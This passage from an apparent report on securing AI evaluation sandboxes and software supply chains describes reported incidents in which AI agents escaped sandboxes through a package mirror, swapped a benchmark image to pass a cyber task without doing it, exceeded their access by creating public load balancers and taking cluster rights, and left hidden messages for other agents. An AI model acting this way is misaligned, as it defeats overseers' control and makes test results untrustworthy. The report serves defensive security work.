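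A matching digest shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the digest, but not where the file came from. A signature ties the digest to whoever holds a particular private key. Provenance is a signed record of how a package was built that names the build service, source code and settings. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build services by how much others can trust these records. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing its signing key.

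A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a package or image. A vulnerability scanner compares such a list with databases of known flaws. A waiting period makes the installer ignore very new releases, so other people have time to find malware in them. According to Willison, most of the main Python and JavaScript installers added or improved this setting between September 2025 and April 2026.

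| Tool | Question it answers | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with digests | Is this the same file as before? | A file that was already bad when the lab recorded its digest |
| Signature | Who vouched for this file? | Malware signed with a stolen key |
| Provenance | Who built it, and from what? | Malicious code that ran inside the genuine build |
| SBOM | What is inside? | A listed component with an unknown flaw |
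| Vulnerability scan | Does it have a known flaw? | A zero-day |
| Waiting period | Have others had time to find malware? | Malware that stays hidden for longer, and most honest bugs |

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. An evaluation harness that used such a library would load it into the process that holds the keys to the model's host.

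The attackers apparently got in through a security tool. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe a build system that ran the vulnerability scanner Trivy without pinning its version. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials for publishing releases, which the build system kept in the same environment. A scanner is itself a dependency, and this one had access to credentials it didn't need.

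The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and left LiteLLM's main source code on GitHub alone, so someone who carefully reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong. Willison points to a simpler clue in the malicious versions' lack of a matching GitHub release.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate, because it runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. It estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time simply took the newest version.

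Pinning protected other installations. LiteLLM's official container image, for example, did not pick up the malware because it fixed the versions of its dependencies. A one-day waiting period would also have worked. SBOMs would have helped with the clean-up, since many organisations had LiteLLM only because other software depended on it. An analysis that Willison cites found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not pin it tightly enough to keep the malware out. A lab with an SBOM for each image could have searched them all for the two malicious versions.

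### Two attacks that reached OpenAI

A week later, on March 31, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library with 101 million downloads a week. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated job for signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job referred to an outside component by a movable tag instead of an exact commit (a fixed version of the source code), and it did not require new packages to reach a minimum age before it used them. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not obtain the signing certificate, partly because of the order of the job's steps. It replaced the certificate anyway, since a thief could have used it to pass off malware as an OpenAI app.

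The next attack, on May 11, was a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. It began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

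The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance. TanStack's build automation had run an outsider's proposed code with the project's own permissions. That code planted files in a shared cache, and the genuine release job later used them. The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, because the malware had run there. SLSA (2026) points out that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, and that a Level 3 service would have kept the planted files out of the release. A lab that accepted any package with valid provenance from the expected builder would have let the malware in.

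Two other checks could have caught it. Both jobs that published malware failed, so an alert about packages published by failed jobs could have cut the exposure by hours. An independent party could also have rebuilt the packages from TanStack's source on its own machines and found that the results differed from the published versions. Google's OSS Rebuild project does this kind of check, but Willison counted only 9,513 rebuilt packages across three registries in July 2025.

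The worm reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole what the company calls limited credential material from internal code repositories. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) says the repositories contained signing certificates for the company's apps, which OpenAI again replaced. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had altered its software or reached customer data.

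OpenAI had sped up its rollout of a minimum package age after the Axios attack. But 41 days later the minimum had not reached these two devices, where it would have prevented the download. A lab can avoid this gap by enforcing the minimum once, at its package mirror, and preventing its machines from downloading packages any other way. Protecting the mirror then becomes even more important.

### What a clean package leaves open

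The package mirror that OpenAI's agents escaped through would probably have passed all these checks. Its copy of Artifactory was presumably genuine, and a scanner could not have flagged the token flaw that agents used in June because JFrog had not yet disclosed it. OpenAI hasn't published the results of any such checks, so this is an inference from the dates.

A lab therefore also needs to know what a sandbox can send to each component, what the component is allowed to do, and whether one sandbox can leave something in it that another will use. A lab that sets priorities by the answers will work in a different order from the usual one, which starts with the most severe published flaws.

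| Component | What a sandbox can send it | What it can do | Can one sandbox affect others through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Requests, throughout a test | Reach the internet and supply software to many machines | Yes, if they share a cache |
| Container runtime | Files that the runtime handles during setup or when entering the container | Act as root on the host | Yes, after an escape |
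| Library used by the harness | The model's output | Use the harness's keys and read expected answers | Yes, if one process runs several tests |
| Ordinary tool in the task image | Anything | Only what the sandbox can do | Not normally, if each test starts afresh |

A flaw in an image-editing tool inside the sandbox may have a high severity score and still matter little, because the model can already run any code there. A modest flaw in the package mirror deserves faster attention. For example, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives a score of 5.3 out of 10 to the flaw that let agents substitute a benchmark image, partly because an attacker needs a login and favourable conditions. At OpenAI, many sandboxes had started with a login, and persistent agents had plenty of time to look for the right conditions.

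The last thing to check is how quickly the lab can install a fix, and whether it can do so without waiting for another company. If a component is exposed to sandboxes, holds powerful credentials and takes weeks to update, replacing it with something simpler may be safer than vetting it more carefully.

### The substituted benchmark image

Artifactory stored container images as well as packages. Starting July 9, a model working on a cyber evaluation tried to replace a stored image from the CyberGym benchmark. OpenAI says the model was trying to make its assigned target start from an image the model controlled. The model could then have run commands on the target and completed the task without finding the intended weakness.

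The flaw let a user write image data outside the place where Artifactory should have stored it. As a result, Artifactory's cache held the agents' image under the trusted image's name. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the substitute.

Whether such a substitute would run depends on how a lab requests its images. When a runtime requests an image by name and tag, the mirror returns a manifest, a short file that lists the digests of the image's layers. The runtime then checks each layer against the manifest. This check would not have caught the substitute, because the agents had supplied both the layers and a matching manifest.

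When the runtime requests an image by digest, it calculates the digest of the manifest the mirror sends and rejects the manifest if the two digests don't match. The agents could not realistically have made a different manifest with the same digest, because a 256-bit digest such as SHA-256 would have required about 2^256 attempts.

| How the lab requests the image | Likely result after the substitution | What the lab still has to trust |
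|---|---|---|
| By name and tag | The agents' image starts | The mirror's cache |
| By digest | The runtime rejects the image, and the task does not start | The copy from which someone recorded the digest |
| By name, with a signature check | The check rejects the image, unless the agents have an accepted key | The signing key and the system that performs the check |

These results are inferences from how registries and runtimes normally work, since OpenAI hasn't reported testing them. OpenAI also doesn't say which method its evaluations used, but it warns that later requests for the trusted image could have received the substitute. This suggests that at least some requests identified the image by name.

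A digest protects the lab only if it came from an untampered copy of the image. If an employee had updated the digest after July 9 by fetching the current one from the same mirror, the lab would have pinned the agents' image. The lab should get digests from the benchmark's publisher through a channel other than the mirror, and store them where no sandbox can change them. The harness must also stop if the digest doesn't match, because retrying by name to keep the test running would bypass the check.

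A signature check would mainly help when the image changes. If the benchmark's publisher released and signed a corrected image, the lab could accept it without relying on the mirror to identify the genuine version. If the publisher doesn't sign its images, the lab can inspect them and sign them with its own key. An old image with known flaws, or a different image from the same publisher, may still pass a signature check, so checking the digest as well is safer for a test that has to be repeatable.

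The key used to verify an image's signature needs the same care as the image. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. It recommends fetching its public key from a fixed commit, because a release tag can be moved unless rules prevent it. The check also has to run somewhere the agents can't control. With the cluster rights they gained on July 19, OpenAI's agents could probably have turned off a signature check that ran inside the cluster.

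JFrog fixed the flaw in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) shows that the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 27 and set a September 10 deadline for fixing it. The listing may reflect only what OpenAI's agents had done in July.

### When to wait and when to patch

Waiting to update protects a lab from malicious releases but leaves it exposed to flaws that a new release fixes. The dates in 2026 show how much the right choice depends on why the lab is updating.

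| Case | What happened | Effect of waiting three days |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM versions | PyPI quarantined them after 2 hours 32 minutes | The lab avoids the malware |
| Malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package | PyPI quarantined them after 3 hours 42 minutes | The lab avoids the malware |
| marimo's unprotected terminal, CVE-2026-39987 | Sysdig recorded an attack within ten hours of disclosure | The server stays vulnerable for at least 62 hours after the first recorded attack |
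| Artifactory flaw CVE-2026-82329 | Disclosed by August 28, and on the US list of exploited flaws by September 2 | The lab installs the fix on August 31, perhaps before attacks begin |

For CVE-2026-82329, a seven-day wait would have lasted until September 4, two days after the US government listed the flaw. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security named fixed versions for six release lines of Artifactory, so a lab could get the fix without moving to the newest line. This makes a quick update less likely to break something else, and the risk of breakage is a common reason for delay.

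The sensible policy is to wait before installing routine updates but install security fixes right away. PyPI recommends this policy and notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating dependencies, already skip the waiting period for security fixes. An attacker could try to exploit this exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent security fix. A lab can make this harder by skipping the wait only when an independent vulnerability database lists the release as the fixed version, a condition the malicious LiteLLM releases would not have met.

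Waiting periods also depend on other people trying new releases sooner. Users reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI, and the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If everybody waited three days, some attacks might go unnoticed until the third day. However, malware hunters can examine a package without using it in their own products. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan new uploads, and reports from trusted researchers automatically triggered telnyx's quarantine. The waiting period probably works well as long as some people keep examining new releases in isolated environments.

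It would also have protected the systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, which PyPI removed within about an hour. The model was an outside attacker in that case, and the ordinary defence still applied.

Waiting to install a fix is much harder to justify when a model can reach the flaw from its sandbox, because the model may exploit a newly published flaw during a test, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19. If a lab can't install the fix at once, it should disconnect the affected component from its sandboxes or pause the tests that need it.

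### Pins that nobody updates

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also measured how quickly fixes reach the five sandbox products they compared. Every flaw in runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had a fix on the day its maintainers disclosed it, except for one runc flaw that took 26 days. gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the CVEs appeared.

These figures show that an operator could usually have had a fix on the day a flaw became public. They don't measure how quickly the developers write fixes, because maintainers normally keep a reported flaw secret until the fix is ready and then publish both together. The delay is then zero even if the work took months.

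The products that use this software often took much longer to adopt the fixes. The study's figures run to May 21, 2026.

| Product | Age of its fixed engine version | Serious flaw still present | Time since the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| gvisor | None, if the operator follows new releases | None known | – |
| daytona | Gets current runc through Docker | None of the runc flaws in the study | – |
| e2b, self-hosted default | 399 days | CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker | At least 44 days |
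| arrakis | 471 days | CVE-2026-27211 in Cloud Hypervisor | At least 90 days |
| arrakis | 471 days | CVE-2026-45782 in Cloud Hypervisor | At least 7 days |

The 471-day figure overstates the danger, because an old version is not necessarily a vulnerable one. arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, but only two of them fixed serious flaws during the study period, so its longest exposure to a serious flaw after a fix was released was about 90 days. For e2b, the practical risk also depends on whether the operator uses the optional Firecracker component that contains the flaw. The study had no data on which version e2b's own cloud service runs.

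Even 90 days is far too long to leave the sandbox around a capable model unpatched. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had published the fix, but arrakis pinned a single version in its installation script and had no automatic process for updating it.

How a lab installs a product can also matter. The study reports that Ubuntu 24.04 did not fix the three runc flaws of November 2025 in its ordinary runc package, because it judged the change too intrusive. Ubuntu's November notice covered a separately packaged version. A lab using the ordinary package could have installed every available update and still had all three flaws. To detect them, it would have needed to check its runc version against the runc maintainers' advisory.

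Labs have good reason to keep old software in a task's image. Changing it may make this year's scores no longer comparable with last year's, and a cyber test may need a deliberately vulnerable target. These reasons rarely apply to the runtime, the host's kernel or the package mirror, so a lab can pin the task image by digest for years and still update everything around it within days. It should record the versions of both with each result, in case an update affects the scores.

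### When models write the infrastructure

People who vet dependencies usually assume that the lab's own staff write the code connecting them, but models now write some of it. OpenAI says it monitors its internal coding agents and uses its own models to search important infrastructure for vulnerabilities. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an article from Axios (the news site, not the JavaScript library), reports that an OpenAI speaker recommended having agents write security fixes to keep up with attackers.

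There is a good case for using models to vet and maintain dependencies. Models can read more code than a security team can, and they have found flaws in software that sandboxes depend on. They can also help vet packages. Callum McMahon, the developer who reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious, and Willison notes that Claude suggested the right security contact. The delays at arrakis and e2b show how much damage neglecting routine maintenance can do.

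The obvious danger is that a model makes an honest mistake and nobody notices. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install it. Developers call this slopsquatting. A lab can guard against it by requiring approval for every new name in a lockfile, whether a person or a model proposed it.

A deliberate attack is harder to rule out than it was a year ago. In AISI's test, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and during the July incident OpenAI's agents changed one of Hugging Face's private repositories and proposed merging their work. Neither case shows that a model would sabotage its own lab's sandbox. But a model that will change an outsider's code to finish a task might also weaken a restriction in its lab's code, particularly if that restriction has kept it from completing a task.

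Review before merging is the usual safeguard, and it worked in both cases insofar as nobody merged the code. At Hugging Face, though, the proposal had already triggered the repository's automatic checks, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal over the network. The TanStack attack also began with a proposed change that ran before anyone had accepted it. Build systems should therefore run unreviewed code in its own sandbox, with no access to publishing credentials or to any cache that later releases will use.

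There is little public evidence about how labs review code written by models. OpenAI's incident report describes monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of sabotage, deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Before July, this monitoring focused more on internal coding than on research workloads, so OpenAI watched its coding agents more closely than the models that escaped. The report does not specify who must approve a change written by a model, or whether another model's approval is enough. A monitor can catch a model that writes down a bad plan, but it is less useful against a mistake the model hasn't recognised.

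SLSA's newer Source Track could make some of this easier to check. It records which identities took part in a change and whether the change met the project's review rules, which would reveal changes that skipped review. But two recorded approvals mean little if both come from copies of the same model, which may miss the same flaws. For code that defines the sandbox's boundary, a lab should want approval from a person, and preferably an automated review by a different model from the one that wrote the code.

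Some of these changes are easy to approve without understanding them. A new image digest appears in a code review as one string of 64 characters replacing another, and the reviewer can't tell by looking whether the new one is right. If a model with permission to edit the list inserted the digest of a malicious image, the runtime would accept that image as genuine. The reviewer needs to fetch the image from its publisher and calculate the digest independently, or have a separate system do so.

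A person can usually check an urgent fix in minutes if the lab has prepared for it. Most such fixes come from the maintainers of runc, Linux or Artifactory, and installing one usually means changing a version number and a digest. Requiring human approval can therefore work even when attackers move within hours, although delay is the main objection to it. A model's own rewrite of the sandbox's network rules deserves a slower review, and the lab can pause the affected tests while that happens.

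## Network isolation, credentials and independent layers

Careful updates and code review make exploitable flaws in the software around a sandbox less likely, but some will remain. The harm a model can do by exploiting one depends on which other machines it can reach and which passwords and keys it finds there.

### Indirect routes to the internet

The workloads behind the July incident had no direct internet access. OpenAI concluded that this restriction is not enough if a sandbox can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead outside. The package mirror was one such route, and the company's web cache was another. OpenAI meant the cache for reading, but on May 26 agents used it to write a file to a Hugging Face repository. A read-only cache has to reject requests that would change anything on the remote server. Even then, an agent can send information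 out by including it in the addresses it requests.

Cloud interfaces are a less obvious route. Cloud customers rent machines and change network settings by sending requests to the provider, so a program with the right credentials can open a new connection from inside. OpenAI's agents did this on July 19 by creating public load balancers. A private link joins two cloud networks without crossing the public internet, so a firewall that checks only internet traffic may miss it, even though the service at the other end may be connected to the internet.

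DNS is easy to overlook because most software needs it to look up addresses. OpenAI fixed a DNS leak in ChatGPT's code sandbox in February. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), an essay by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reports that in September OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. The pause came about two months after the company began closing the routes from the July incident.

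A sandbox is fully cut off from the internet only if nothing it sends can make another machine contact the internet for it. A lab can check this by listing every service the sandbox can reach, then everything those services can reach, and continuing until the list stops growing.

### From full disconnection to filtered access

| Network access | What it blocks | What can still go wrong | Tests it rules out |
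|---|---|---|---|
| None, with packages loaded in advance | Routes through mirrors, caches and DNS | An escape to the host, or an attack on the harness through the model's output | Live web research, and tasks that need unforeseen packages |
| A read-only mirror with a fixed set of packages and no outside connection | Forwarded requests to the internet, and messages left for other runs | A flaw that lets the model take over the mirror | Live web research, and tasks that need packages outside the set |
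| Live access through a filter | Direct connections to unapproved sites | Approved sites that pass data on or accept changes | Tests that need the whole web |

Fully disconnecting the sandbox is more practical than it sounds. The harness can pass the model's commands through a channel that the host controls, so the sandbox needs no network connection to receive them. Labs can still run cyber tests that involve networks by putting simulated targets inside the closed environment. The main drawback is that a model may fail a task because a package is missing. A lab can reduce this problem by having a person or a weaker model try the task first and recording which packages they need.

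A mirror may not be read-only in practice even if agents have no permission to upload files. OpenAI's agents left messages in the names of cached folders. A mirror should count as read-only if no request changes what another sandbox can find there. A simple file server with a fixed set of packages can meet that standard more easily than a caching server that fetches new ones on demand.

Filtered access usually relies on an allowlist, a list of approved destinations. In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the way an approved server handled digital certificates could make it contact an unapproved server and pass on data from the sandbox. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so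 its traffic looked normal. Vercel had told AIR it needed time to find a fix. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

AIR demonstrated a way to leak data, not to take over the host, so the headline's "path to escape" is a little strong. A leak could still expose credentials or unpublished test material. Vercel Sandbox runs code in Firecracker microVMs, but these could not prevent the leak because the data left through a permitted connection. An allowlist limits which servers a sandbox contacts directly, but the lab must also consider what those servers will do with the requests.

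### Credentials that expire with the run

OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential let many agents act under one identity, which made it harder to tell them apart or cut off just one. A safer system issues a new token for each run. The token identifies the run and allows only what the task requires. It expires at the run's time limit, or the harness cancels it if the run ends early. If an agent posts its token where others can read it, they can use it only until that run ends and only for what its task requires, and the run can be identified from the server's log.

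*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published on November 12, also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. But this protection depends on the service that issues them. On July 9, three days after OpenAI finished withdrawing the shared credential from new workloads, agents obtained year-long Artifactory tokens without logging in. A stolen signing key is worse, because an attacker can use it to make new tokens whenever the lab revokes the old ones.

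A credential's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. At Hugging Face, one agent took a production machine's temporary credentials and could read information about that machine and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets and for a wider listing. Another agent had a worker's service account token, which let it read a secret belonging to the company's Kubernetes access tool. It used that secret to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gain administrator-level access to a cluster.

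The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. It recommends tying each permission to a particular identity, action, resource and set of conditions. If one agent passes work to another, the second should never receive broader permissions than the first.

These limits do little good if the machine that hosts the sandboxes also stores powerful credentials. An agent that escapes and becomes root can read the files and memory of other programs on that machine. Encrypting a secret there helps little if one of those programs can decrypt it. A lab should keep keys for the model's host, the image registry and the cloud account on machines that never run a model's commands. If a sandbox needs an outside service, a proxy on another machine can add the key to approved requests. An agent might still misuse the service through the proxy,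 but it could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

The host's cloud identity also counts as a secret, because many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from the provider without a password. Agents collected credentials of this kind from Hugging Face's workers. The host's identity should therefore have almost no rights, even if no key is stored on the disk.

### When two layers count as one

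Suppose that a sandbox and a network filter each fail in 1% of runs. The chance that both fail in the same run is:

P(both fail) = P(sandbox fails) × P(filter fails, given that the sandbox has failed)

If the failures are independent, the filter still has a 1% chance of failing when the sandbox fails, so the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If some failures have a common cause that opens both layers at once, that probability is much higher, even though each layer still fails in only 1% of runs.

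| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail | Expected double failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 |
| One in ten | About 0.11% | 11 |
| Half | About 0.5% | 50 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

If just one failure in ten has a common cause, adding the filter reduces the risk by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred, and if all the failures do, the filter doesn't reduce the risk at all.

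Layers of protection that share a kernel can fail together, since a single kernel flaw may defeat all of a container's restrictions and a firewall on the same host. A shared credential has a similar effect if it allows changes to both the sandboxes and the network rules, as cluster administrator rights often do.

In July the common cause was a shared service, because the sandbox and OpenAI's outbound network controls both allowed requests to Artifactory.

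Running containers inside a virtual machine, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises, makes the layers of isolation more independent than nesting one container in another. The container's isolation depends on the guest's kernel and the virtual machine's depends on the hypervisor, so a flaw in the guest's kernel doesn't normally let an attacker escape both.

OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, and says that agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. That is too optimistic if a broken control stays broken, because agents can get past one, record how they did it and attack the next days later. In July they had a message board where they could share what they learned. A lab gets the full benefit of a second control only if it notices that the first has failed and repairs it before agents get past the second.

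### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made some changes as soon as it understood the incident and described others in its August report as unfinished.

| Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove Artifactory from the affected research environment | Done |
| Require a microVM for every workload in that environment | Done |
| Delete private links between the sandboxes and the web cache | Done |
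| Prevent the creation of load balancers open to the internet | Done |
| Control network access separately at the sandbox and across the cluster | Described as in place for high-risk and untrusted code |
| Isolate, restrict or replace other services that sandboxes can reach | Under way |
| Install more sensors on host machines | Under way |
| Build tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent or task type | In development |
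| Stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |

Removing Artifactory probably mattered most, because it had undermined the other layers. Requiring microVMs would not have been enough, since the agents had already taken control of a virtual machine in July.

OpenAI at first denied the sandboxes all outbound access, but its August plan lets high-risk workloads use a cached internet service if their work requires it. Other research workloads may fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. The cached service is a deliberate indirect route to the internet, so its safety depends on what the cache will forward.

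Under its stricter new rules, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Responders would have been expected to pause the ExploitGym run after the June 27 alert, because they had traced the alert to real misuse of Artifactory.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, reports that the company built offline environments, added layers of isolation and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI also announced that it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

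It is better for OpenAI's own testers to find these flaws than for models to find them during an ordinary evaluation. But the findings came three months after OpenAI made microVMs mandatory, so "done" in the table means only that the company had introduced the measure. Attacks by the strongest available models are a demanding test, but they can't show how many flaws remain, and a later model may find some that today's models missed.

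### Practice at other organisations

AISI's Inspect toolkit lets testers match the isolation to the risk. It includes plugins for Docker Compose and Kubernetes and, for high-risk evaluations, one for Proxmox, which manages virtual machines. Virtual machines would not have prevented AISI's incident in July, because its agents used internet access that AISI had given them.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after that incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI says it has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It completed this first phase of changes with support from the NCSC and was able to resume most evaluation work that week.

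Anthropic requires similar measures from outside evaluators. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), which covers agents in everyday use rather than in tests, divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic says better safeguards and training have reduced the likelihood, but its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Limits on access therefore matter even for a model that rarely misbehaves. If training halves the chance of a failure but wider access triples the damage, the expected harm rises by half.

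METR's platform is built on Inspect, so it can use the same kinds of sandbox, but this doesn't show which ones METR uses for its riskiest tests. Google DeepMind appears to have published much less about how it isolates evaluations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, includes Google among the companies that say their models left test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations or websites.

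### Official guidance

In August 2026 the NCSC published interim guidance on AI agents, which formal guidance will replace (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). The NCSC advises operators to block network access by default where possible. Its four-level scale for network restrictions runs from unrestricted access to no external network with a locally hosted model, according to digit.fyi. An organisation that tests another company's model through an online interface cannot reach the most restrictive level, even if the sandbox itself is offline.

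A similar scale for computing runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency also recommends separating the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model, where possible. This advice applies directly to the July incident, in which a supporting service gave agents a way into the rest of the research environment.

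NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices specifically for incidents during training and evaluation. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, so the guidance applies to existing systems. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI might have prevented the second escape if it had thoroughly checked the mirror's other outbound paths before it resumed testing on July 7.

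According to Johnson, the agencies also advise labs to search for hidden communication between agents, to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart work, and not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. A monitor built on the same model as the agent isn't independent of it and may miss the same things. Technical limits on network access avoid this weakness because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

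Australia's guidance covers tests of cyber capabilities, including tests with reduced safeguards. It recommends practising emergency shutdowns and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. None of these documents makes the measures compulsory. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes developing voluntary practices with industry that could later inform formal standards.

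### Can sandboxing be enough?

Stronger sandboxes alone do not stop agents from influencing each other through shared services. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but the instructions they left in a shared package cache changed what other agents did. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green argues that email, Slack or shared documents could also carry instructions between personal agents, and that malicious instructions could then spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. He notes that OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such instructions, but that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild.

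The optimistic view is that labs can contain agents if they apply familiar security measures properly. Experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that such measures and policy choices can largely control the risks from language models. The July incident offers some support for this view. OpenAI gave many agents one credential, left a published kernel flaw unpatched for weeks and let a test continue after an alert. Some stricter controls worked, including the outbound network block at OpenAI and the limited machine credentials at Hugging Face. A lab can also remove software, connections and secrets so that an agent has little to attack and little to gain by escaping.

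On the pessimistic view, capable agents will find flaws even in well-built sandboxes. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester at the security firm Trail of Bits who expected GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine but was struck by how often it succeeded and by the methods it used. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain such an agent, and that even running one with a display adds risk. A small virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker exposes much less code, so this result alone doesn't rule out a better design. OpenAI's October findings are stronger evidence for the pessimistic view, because its agents escaped virtual machines that the company had deliberately hardened.

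These findings mean that a lab can't rely on the virtual machine alone, but they don't rule out containment. An agent that escapes onto a disconnected host with no useful credentials still has to find a way off that machine. A harder objection to answer is that a completely closed sandbox has limited use. The lab has to take results out, and many tests need packages, web access or cooperation between agents. Each of these adds a route the lab must protect.

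Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which tests a lab is willing to give up. The case for containment is fairly strong for a coding or hacking task that can run offline, if the lab keeps secrets off the host and treats the model's output as hostile. The case is much weaker for a long test with live web access, because the lab must predict how every reachable service will respond to an agent trying to get past the isolation.

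Agents in everyday products are even harder to isolate. Most customers have little use for a personal assistant that cannot read email or open shared documents, so developers have to rely more on training, narrow permissions and approval for risky actions.
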